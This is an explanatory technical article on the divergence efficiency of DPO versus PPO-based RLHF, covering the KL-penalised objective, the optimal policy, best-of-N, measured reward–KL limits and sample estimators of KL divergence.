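# Divergence efficiency of direct preference optimisation and PPO-based RLHF

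## The two training methods and the question between them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Both start from a model that can already follow instructions, and both learn from pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. RLHF first uses the pairs to train a separate scoring model, then trains the language model to score well, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO leaves out the scoring model and fits the language model to the pairs directly. Both methods move the model away from its starting point, and too much movement damages it. A method's divergence efficiency is the reward it gains for a given amount of that movement.

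PPO came first, and later developers followed the way OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO as a simpler substitute in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and developers adopted it quickly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised up to November 2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

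### Policies, reference models and preference pairs

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

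In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The episode ends when the response ends, so the action cannot affect any later situation.

The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. It usually comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example answers. When no such model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the data.

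Preference data consist of prompts with two responses each, one marked as preferred. People find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to write a good one, so comparisons take less effort to collect than demonstrations. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for the supervised stage, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the scoring model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

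To turn comparisons into scores, both methods rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the first response has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the first response should win about 73 out of 100 comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, because the formula depends only on the gap. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and raw scores from different reward models cannot be compared.

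### The objective

RLHF and DPO start from the same formal goal. Among all policies, find the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy's responses are typically about 20 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the divergence is about 3 nats, since $e^3\approx 20$. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the divergence is zero.

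The coefficient β is the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, going from 5 nats to 10 adds a penalty of half a unit of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than that. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as a study of how to use a "KL budget", the amount of divergence a method is allowed.

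The reward in the formula is almost never what developers care about. They want to raise the true reward, the actual quality of the answers, but they have only a proxy reward learned from a finite set of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues say that penalising distance from the reference policy keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate. They add that the penalty preserves variety, since an unpenalised policy might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also credits the penalty with maintaining exploration during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, adds that maximising a learned reward alone can make training unstable, especially when the reward model is imperfect. These sources share the concern that a policy far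 from the reference may score well on the proxy for reasons unrelated to quality.

### How PPO-based RLHF works

Developers first fit the reward model. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on the preference data. For each pair the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the example above, the preferred response scores 1 higher, so the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the loss would be about 1.31. Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

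Then a loop begins. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. From that score the training program subtracts the KL penalty, so that the quantity PPO maximises is

$$r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

In practice, the program subtracts the penalty token by token, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3. The log-ratio is about 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the program subtracts about 0.07 from the reward. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the program adds a small amount instead, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses cannot be negative. Early implementations adjusted β during training to hold the divergence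 near a chosen target, while most current ones keep it fixed.

A response's score alone is a poor guide to what to change, because some prompts are easier than others. PPO therefore trains another network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward the rest of the response will bring, net of KL penalties. The advantage $A_t$ is the actual result minus this prediction. The update is meant to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

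The last step is the update, which PPO deliberately restrains. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, a token's gradient drops to zero once the token has become 20 per cent more likely, if its advantage is positive, or 20 per cent less likely, if its advantage is negative. After a few gradient steps (commonly one to four, according to Lambert), the new policy generates a fresh batch.

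This clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy from where it was just before, but many small moves can still add up. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model. The two are easily confused, partly because "trust region" is used for both: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL term "the trust region of RLHF", while Lambert uses "trust region" for the clipping range.

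PPO-based RLHF uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. It also requires generating text throughout training, which is slow. Much of DPO's appeal came from reducing these computing demands and the number of settings that can go wrong.

### How DPO works

DPO trains the policy with a single loss on the preference pairs. Write $h(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, the same quantity that the KL penalty charges for in RLHF. The loss, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, is then

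$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the reward of each response replaced by β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive this substitution from the objective above and call the new quantity an implicit reward. Training becomes a classification problem of predicting which of two responses the annotator preferred.

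The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit reward currently is. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Suppose that after some training at β = 0.1, the preferred response has gained 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 3. The gap in implicit reward is then 0.5, the predicted preference is 0.62, and the weight has fallen to 0.38. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight, and those it ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

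β plays a less direct part here than in PPO. At β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of 10 nats between the two log-ratios; at β = 1 it takes a gap of 1 nat. A small β thus makes room for large departures from the reference model, as it does in RLHF. But the loss involves only the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. Nothing in DPO training measures it, and a developer who wants to know how far the model has moved has to sample from it and check.

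Direct preference methods train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Besides DPO, they include SLiC, which came slightly earlier, and IPO, which changes the loss to reduce overfitting.

### The loss and the data source

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their training responses, so a comparison between them varies two things at once. PPO uses a policy-gradient loss, which weights each sampled token by its advantage, while DPO uses a pairwise classification loss. PPO is also on-policy, so it learns from responses the current policy has just generated. DPO in its original form is offline and learns from a fixed set of responses collected before training began.

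These choices tend to occur together for a practical reason. A reward model can score any response, including one that no annotator has seen, so PPO can keep generating new ones. DPO relies on preference labels, which exist only for pairs that someone has already labelled. However, developers have built methods that combine the choices differently.

| | On-policy responses | Responses from elsewhere |
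|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient loss | PPO-based RLHF | Off-policy variants such as TOPR |
| Pairwise classification loss | Online DPO | Standard DPO |

Online DPO samples new pairs from the current policy during training and gets a preference label for each. TOPR (tapered off-policy REINFORCE) is a policy-gradient algorithm designed to learn stably from responses that the current policy did not generate.

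The distinction between online and offline training is also a matter of degree. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, so by the last step the data come from a slightly older version of the policy. Offline datasets vary widely in how closely they match what the model being trained would write. In the original DPO recipe, the responses come from the reference model, so they resemble the policy's own output at the start of training. Tülu 3 mixed the model's own responses with those of other models. For Olmo 3, by Lambert's account, the preferred responses came from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B.

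If PPO and DPO differ in efficiency, the loss need not be the cause. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), as summarised by Lambert, give some reason to suspect the data. They found that reinforcement learning moves a model less far in KL than supervised fine-tuning does because it samples on-policy, and that pushing down bad responses had no discernible effect. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, not with DPO, so the result is only suggestive here.

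### Reward for the same divergence

Lowering β or training for longer can raise reward by letting the model diverge further from the reference model, so comparing final rewards is not enough to compare the two methods. For example, if one run reaches an average reward of 0.90 at 12 nats and another reaches 0.85 at 4 nats, the second might have passed 0.90 well before 12 nats if it had continued. The two runs could even come from the same method at two values of β. Rafailov and colleagues note in their own evaluation that a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement.

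A proxy reward also becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model. Past some point, further training can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, which is called over-optimisation. Comparing the two methods therefore matters most when the reward is learned from preferences. When training uses checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, developers now often remove the KL penalty.

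Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO gains more reward than PPO at every level of divergence they tested. Lambert, surveying later comparisons, finds DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but he is comparing the trained models' performance without adjusting for how far each has diverged from the reference model. Both findings can be true, since a method could gain more reward over the first few nats of divergence and still end with lower performance. The question is which method gains more reward for the same divergence, and whether the answer stays the same as the KL budget grows.

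## The reward–KL frontier and the best trade-off any method can reach

A run's reward and divergence both depend on β and on when training stops, so researchers run each method with several settings and save checkpoints. They plot each checkpoint's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. The upper edge of a method's points is its reward–KL frontier.

To state this exactly, let $\Pi_M$ be the set of policies that method $M$ can produce. Its frontier at a KL budget of $k$ nats is

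$$F_M(k)=\max\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\;:\;\pi\in\Pi_M,\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le k\,\big\}$$

where the reward and the divergence are both averages over prompts. Method A is more divergence-efficient than method B at budget $k$ if $F_A(k)>F_B(k)$. The comparison always refers to a budget, and a method can be ahead at one budget and behind at another. Subtracting the reference model's own average reward from $F_M(k)$ gives the gain.

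A frontier in this sense never falls as the KL budget grows, since a policy at 3 nats also satisfies a budget of 10 nats. Reward can still fall as KL grows during a single training run, and many published plots show such runs. Nobody can test every setting, so a measured frontier is only a lower bound on what the method could reach.

### Four ways to compare two methods

The clearest result is dominance, where one method's curve lies above the other's at every divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) treats dominance as the mark of a better method. When the curves cross, neither method dominates, and researchers have to compare the reward at a fixed KL, the KL needed for a fixed reward, or the peak reward. These measures can rank the methods differently, as an invented example shows.

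| KL budget (nats) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of method A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gain of method B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

A is ahead at 2 nats, with a gain of 0.8 that B needs about 3 nats to reach. B is ahead at 8 nats, where A's gain is 1.1, which B reaches at only about 5 nats. B also has the higher peak, 1.6 against 1.1. Someone who reports only peaks would therefore call B better, although A is the right choice for staying within 2 nats of the reference model. Comparing peak rewards leaves out divergence unless the researchers first fix a range of KL and look for the peak inside it, in which case the peak is the frontier's value at the upper end of the range.

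### The optimal policy

For a given reward and reference model there is a highest possible frontier, and a short derivation finds it. Take one prompt and consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

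$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Now put this expression for $r$ into the objective that RLHF and DPO share. For any policy π, the reference probabilities cancel and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximises the objective.

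A prompt with three possible responses shows the effect. The last two columns give the optimal policy at two values of β.

| | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Fair response | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Good response | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

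Halving β raises the reward by another 0.41 and almost triples the divergence. A policy that always gives the good response has a reward of 2 and a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and diverging further does not increase the reward.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. PPO approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error. DPO doesn't need $Z$. In the rearranged formula, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Rafailov and colleagues derive the implicit reward in the DPO loss this way.

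### Why varying β traces the limit

Suppose the optimal policy for some β has a divergence of $k$ nats. Take any other policy with a divergence of at most $k$. By the identity above, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\beta\log Z+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

which cannot exceed $\beta\log Z+\beta k$, the reward of $\pi^*$ itself. The argument never mentions how π came about. It covers PPO, DPO, best-of-N and any algorithm that someone may yet invent. As β falls from very large values towards zero, the divergence of $\pi^*$ rises continuously from zero to its maximum, so every budget on the way has an optimal policy, and together these policies form the limit curve. Its slope at each point is the β of that point. An optimal policy at β = 0.1 would gain about 0.1 of reward from one more nat, and since β shrinks along the curve,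 each further nat brings less.

Applying the same β to every prompt makes the best use of an average KL budget. The policy then diverges most on prompts where the reward varies a lot between likely responses, and hardly at all where every response scores about the same. Yang and colleagues instead cap the divergence separately for each prompt, so the highest average reward they can reach is never higher and usually somewhat lower.

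By the same identity, a policy with the same divergence from the reference model as $\pi^*$ earns exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ less reward. Yang and colleagues prove a practical version, in which a policy that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best reward is within ε/β nats of the optimal policy. At β = 0.5, a shortfall of 0.01 leaves a policy at most 0.02 nats from the optimum. Two methods that both come close to the limit at the same budget must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of responses. A method far below the limit at that budget has moved just as far from the reference model, but in ways that increase the reward less.

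In the 2023 sentiment experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO achieved a better reward–KL trade-off than even a version of PPO trained on the true reward. No method can beat an exact maximiser of the true reward at equal KL, so those PPO runs must have fallen short of the optimum of their own objective. The result is evidence about those particular runs and leaves open how well PPO could optimise that objective.

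### The Gaussian case

The limit has a simple form when the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution. Let the mean be 0 and the variance 1. Multiplying the density by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives

$$e^{-r^2/2}\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;e^{-(r-1/\beta)^2/2}$$

which is again a normal distribution with variance 1, now centred on 1/β. The gain is therefore 1/β. The ratio of $\pi^*$ to the reference model depends on a response only through its reward, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between the two normal distributions, which is $1/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating β,

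$$\text{gain}=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

At β = 1, the reward gain is 1 with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. At β = 0.5 the gain is 2 with 2 nats, and at β = 0.25 it is 4 with 8 nats, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. If the rewards have standard deviation σ, the gain is σ times as large at every KL.

Real rewards are not normally distributed, but Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that an upper bound proportional to √KL holds under a weaker condition. The reward must have sub-Gaussian tails under the reference model, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than a normal distribution would allow. The actual limit can be well below this bound. If the reward has a maximum, as a classifier's probability does, the curve must flatten as the policy approaches that maximum.

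### Best-of-N on the same scale

Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is a useful comparison because it involves no training, yet it still defines a policy that has a divergence from the reference model.

To find it, describe each response by its rank $u$ among everything the reference model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the reference model, $u$ is uniform. The highest of N independent draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ under that density is −1/N. The divergence is then the average of the log-density:

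$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln N+(N-1)\Big(-\frac1N\Big)=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16, the KL divergence of best-of-N is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. If rewards are normal with variance 1, best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77, while the most any method can gain at 1.84 nats is √3.67, or about 1.92. Best-of-16 gets 92 per cent of the attainable gain, and this share rises slowly with N.

| N | KL (nats) | Gain | Limit at that KL | Share of limit |
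|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |

The same gap looks larger in nats. The optimal policy achieves a gain of 1.77 with only 1.56 nats of divergence, so best-of-16 uses about 18 per cent more than necessary.

The formula for KL is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation above holds only if ranks are continuous, which in practice means that the same response almost never appears twice among the N. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, the policy approaches always choosing the better output, so its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84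 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing. For long, varied text the error is negligible. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005 nats at N = 16. With short answers, or a model that keeps giving the same one, the formula places best-of-N too far to the right on the plot and makes it look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues offer a corrected estimate that uses the selected response's probability under the reference model.

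Yang and colleagues give a further, theoretical reason for best-of-N's strength, using a simplified model in which tokens are independent of one another and the reward is a sum over tokens. There, best-of-N with N equal to $e^{k}$ approaches the optimal policy for a budget of $k$ nats as responses get longer. Real language models satisfy neither condition. But Yang and colleagues also cite several earlier experiments in which best-of-N had a better trade-off than reinforcement learning, so trained policies had been falling short of the limit for some time before anyone measured it. The drawback of best-of-N is that it requires generating and scoring N responses every time someone uses the model.

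### Estimating the limit for a real model

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured the limit for two language models and placed PPO, DPO and other methods beside it. The four researchers work at Apple. Their first theorem gives the optimal gain exactly, with no assumption about the distribution of rewards, and it follows from the rearranged formula for $r$. Averaging that formula over the optimal policy's responses gives

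$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$$

Averaging it over the reference model's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

Subtract, and $Z$ disappears:

$$\text{optimal gain}=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the three-response example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327, which add up to the gain of 0.65. In the Gaussian case, each is $1/(2\beta^2)$, so the formula gives 1/β as before.

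On its own the theorem is of little practical help, because it refers to a policy that nobody has. A second theorem removes the difficulty. Define the weight $w(y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, which is the factor by which the optimal policy scales up each response. Its average under the reference model is 1. The optimal policy's average reward is the reference model's average of $r\,w$, so

$$\text{optimal gain}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r,w)$$

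The gain and the KL are both computed from averages over the reference model's own responses. A researcher can therefore sample a batch from the reference model, score it once, and reweight the same samples to compute both quantities for any β. Sweeping β traces the whole limit curve before any training.

The estimate becomes less reliable at large divergences, where β is small and a few top-scoring samples carry almost all the weight. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt. They found that 10 or 100 samples put the limit too low and cut the curve off early, while the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincide over most of the range. The estimated divergence from $n$ samples cannot exceed ln $n$, or 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples, because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on the best sample.

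### How far the trained policies fell short

The experiments cover two tasks, safety and summarisation. For safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a supervised fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and used prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions designed to draw out harmful answers. The reward model was another copy of Zephyr-7B, trained on safety comparisons from a separate dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. For summarisation, they used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a policy and a reward model both based on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

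Besides PPO and DPO, they tested GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no value function and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. They tried 13 settings each of PPO and GRPO on the safety task, 15 each on summarisation, and 18 of DPO on each task. The DPO settings combined three values of β (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) with three learning rates and two batch sizes. For best-of-N, they varied N from 1 to 10,000 and used the KL estimate of Beirami and colleagues. The table gives the highest gain that each method's selected run reached within the KL range covered by the estimated limit.

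| | Safety, up to 9.14 nats | Share of limit | Summarisation, up to 7.96 nats | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | | 0.387 | |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.187 | 48% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

For PPO on summarisation, two other runs reached 0.214 and 0.212, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues set them aside as too noisy.

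Best-of-N's near-perfect scores are somewhat less informative than they look. The safety curve ends at 9.14 nats, just under the ceiling of 9.21, and near that end the estimated limit is little more than the score of the best of 10,000 samples. Best-of-10,000 returns that same sample, so the two peaks had to be close. Best-of-N also stayed on or near the curve at smaller divergences, which is more informative and is consistent with the 91 to 94 per cent from the Gaussian calculation.

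The highest reward a method reaches within a fixed KL range is its frontier value at the upper end of that range. On the safety task, PPO is therefore ahead of DPO by 0.39 at a budget of 9.14 nats. On summarisation, DPO is ahead at 7.96 nats, by 0.031 over the PPO run that the researchers selected and by 0.004 over the best noisy PPO run. These peaks do not show which method is ahead at 2 or 3 nats, since on the safety task DPO may have reached its peak of 1.690 at a much smaller divergence than PPO needed for its peak of 2.084. The paper's discussion compares each method with the limit and does not rank PPO against DPO.

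The ranking of PPO and GRPO depends on the measure used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reran both methods with five random seeds and computed the area under each curve of gain against KL, which is larger when gain stays high throughout. GRPO has the higher peak on both tasks, but PPO has the larger area on both, with 4.8 to 5.1 against 3.8 to 4.2 on safety and 1.7 to 2.4 against 1.3 to 2.0 on summarisation. PPO's summarisation areas are not quite consistent with the peaks, because a curve that never rises above 0.187 can enclose at most 1.5 over 7.96 nats. Those areas must come from a wider range of KL or from different runs. The check did not include DPO.

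### Whether the algorithms or the runs are to blame

Monteiro Paes and colleagues see the gap as a sign of "a structural limitation of current RL methods". The GRPO results on the safety task give this some support. Thirteen settings all peaked between 1.89 and 2.12, and bad tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a shortfall that varies so little across settings.

PPO and DPO were far more sensitive to their settings. On the safety task, PPO's peak ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 and DPO's from 0.51 to 1.69. With β at 0.01 and a batch size of 128, raising DPO's learning rate from 1e-7 to 1e-6 cut its peak from 1.690 to 0.516. DPO's best settings were also at a corner of the grid on both tasks, so a wider search may well find better ones. The best safety run used the smallest β, the smallest learning rate and the smaller batch size, while the best summarisation run used the largest of all three.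 PPO's lead of 0.39 on safety is about a third of the spread within either method, so a different set of runs could shrink or reverse it.

Some of DPO's shortfall may come from its training signal rather than from optimisation. PPO and GRPO were trained on scores from the same reward model used to evaluate them, whereas DPO learns only from preference pairs. The covariance formula extends to a policy that is optimal for one reward and scored by another. If both rewards are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the gain on the second is $\rho\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If DPO's implicit reward had a correlation of 0.6 with the reward model, even a perfect DPO run would reach only 60 per cent of the limit, which is roughly what DPO reached on the safety task. The same formula applies to any method when the proxy reward differs from the true one.

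Every trained policy is also at a disadvantage because the limit and best-of-N both use the reward model's scores for responses to the prompt being answered. A trained policy can't use those scores on a new prompt, so it has to generalise from its training prompts, with one set of parameters for all of them. The limit is also the best result over all conceivable policies, and a network of 1 or 7 billion parameters may be unable to represent the policy that achieves it. This part of the gap would remain even with perfect tuning, for both PPO and DPO. To separate it from the rest, one would have to measure PPO and DPO against the limit on their own training prompts, with DPO's preference labels coming from the same reward model that does the scoring. Nobody has yet reported such a test.

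## How divergence and reward are measured

Each point on a reward–KL plot combines an estimate of how far the policy has moved with an estimate of how good its responses are. Researchers can make either estimate in several ways, and the choice can change which method ranks higher.

### Estimating KL from samples

Computing the exact KL divergence between two language models would require summing over every possible response. Researchers instead sample responses from the policy, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences, called log-ratios. *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, describes this procedure as standard practice. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average), but individual log-ratios vary widely and many are negative, so a small sample sometimes gives a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative.

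John Schulman, the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, described two alternatives in *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). Write $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$ for the reference probability of a sampled response divided by its policy probability. The three estimators are

$$k_1=-\ln q,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln q)^2,\qquad k_3=(q-1)-\ln q$$

The first estimator, $k_1$, is the plain log-ratio $-\ln q$, where $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The third, $k_3$, adds $q-1$ to this. The added term averages zero over the policy's responses, because weighting each $q$ by $\pi$ gives the reference probabilities, which sum to one. It therefore leaves the average unchanged, but it can reduce the spread because it tends to be high where $k_1$ is low. Since $\ln q$ never exceeds $q-1$, $k_3$ is never negative. The second estimator, $k_2$, is never negative either, but its average is not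 exactly the KL divergence.

The table works this out for a single choice between three possible tokens.

| Token | Policy | Reference | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.288 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.405 | 0.055 | 0.074 |

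The true divergence is 0.088 nats. Suppose ten draws from the policy give A five times, B three times and C twice, which is close to the expected six, three and one. The averages of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are then −0.022, 0.102 and 0.111.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_3$. At 0.5 nats, the ratios were 2 for $k_1$ and 1.7 for $k_3$, and $k_2$ had a bias of 25 per cent of the true value. Because $k_3$ was unbiased and varied slightly less than $k_2$ in this second test, Schulman concluded that it appeared strictly better than $k_2$.

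For a trained language model, $k_3$ can do worse than even the plain $k_1$. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) used DPO to train GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The $k_1$ estimate was 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one response per prompt. Applied to whole responses, $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained policy hardly ever writes a negative review, but the reference model often does, so $q$ is enormous when one appears. The average of $q$ should be 1, but the gap between the two estimates implies that it was about 0.52. Amini and colleagues attribute this bias to numerical instability in computing $q$. Training code usually applies $k_3$ to each token and adds up the results, which keeps the ratios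 less extreme.

Amini and colleagues recommend an estimator that still uses sampled responses, but computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, over the whole vocabulary, and adds up the results. In the three-token example, a single draw would return 0.088 whichever token came up. The estimate is unbiased and never negative. Its standard deviation in the film-review test was 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples as the plain estimator for the same precision. It adds little computation, because a language model already computes the full distribution at every position.

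Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured KL this way in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using one response to each of 256 prompts. Their general formula for KL inverts the ratio by putting the reference probability in the numerator, which would make every divergence negative or zero. The estimator in their appendix has the ratio the right way round.

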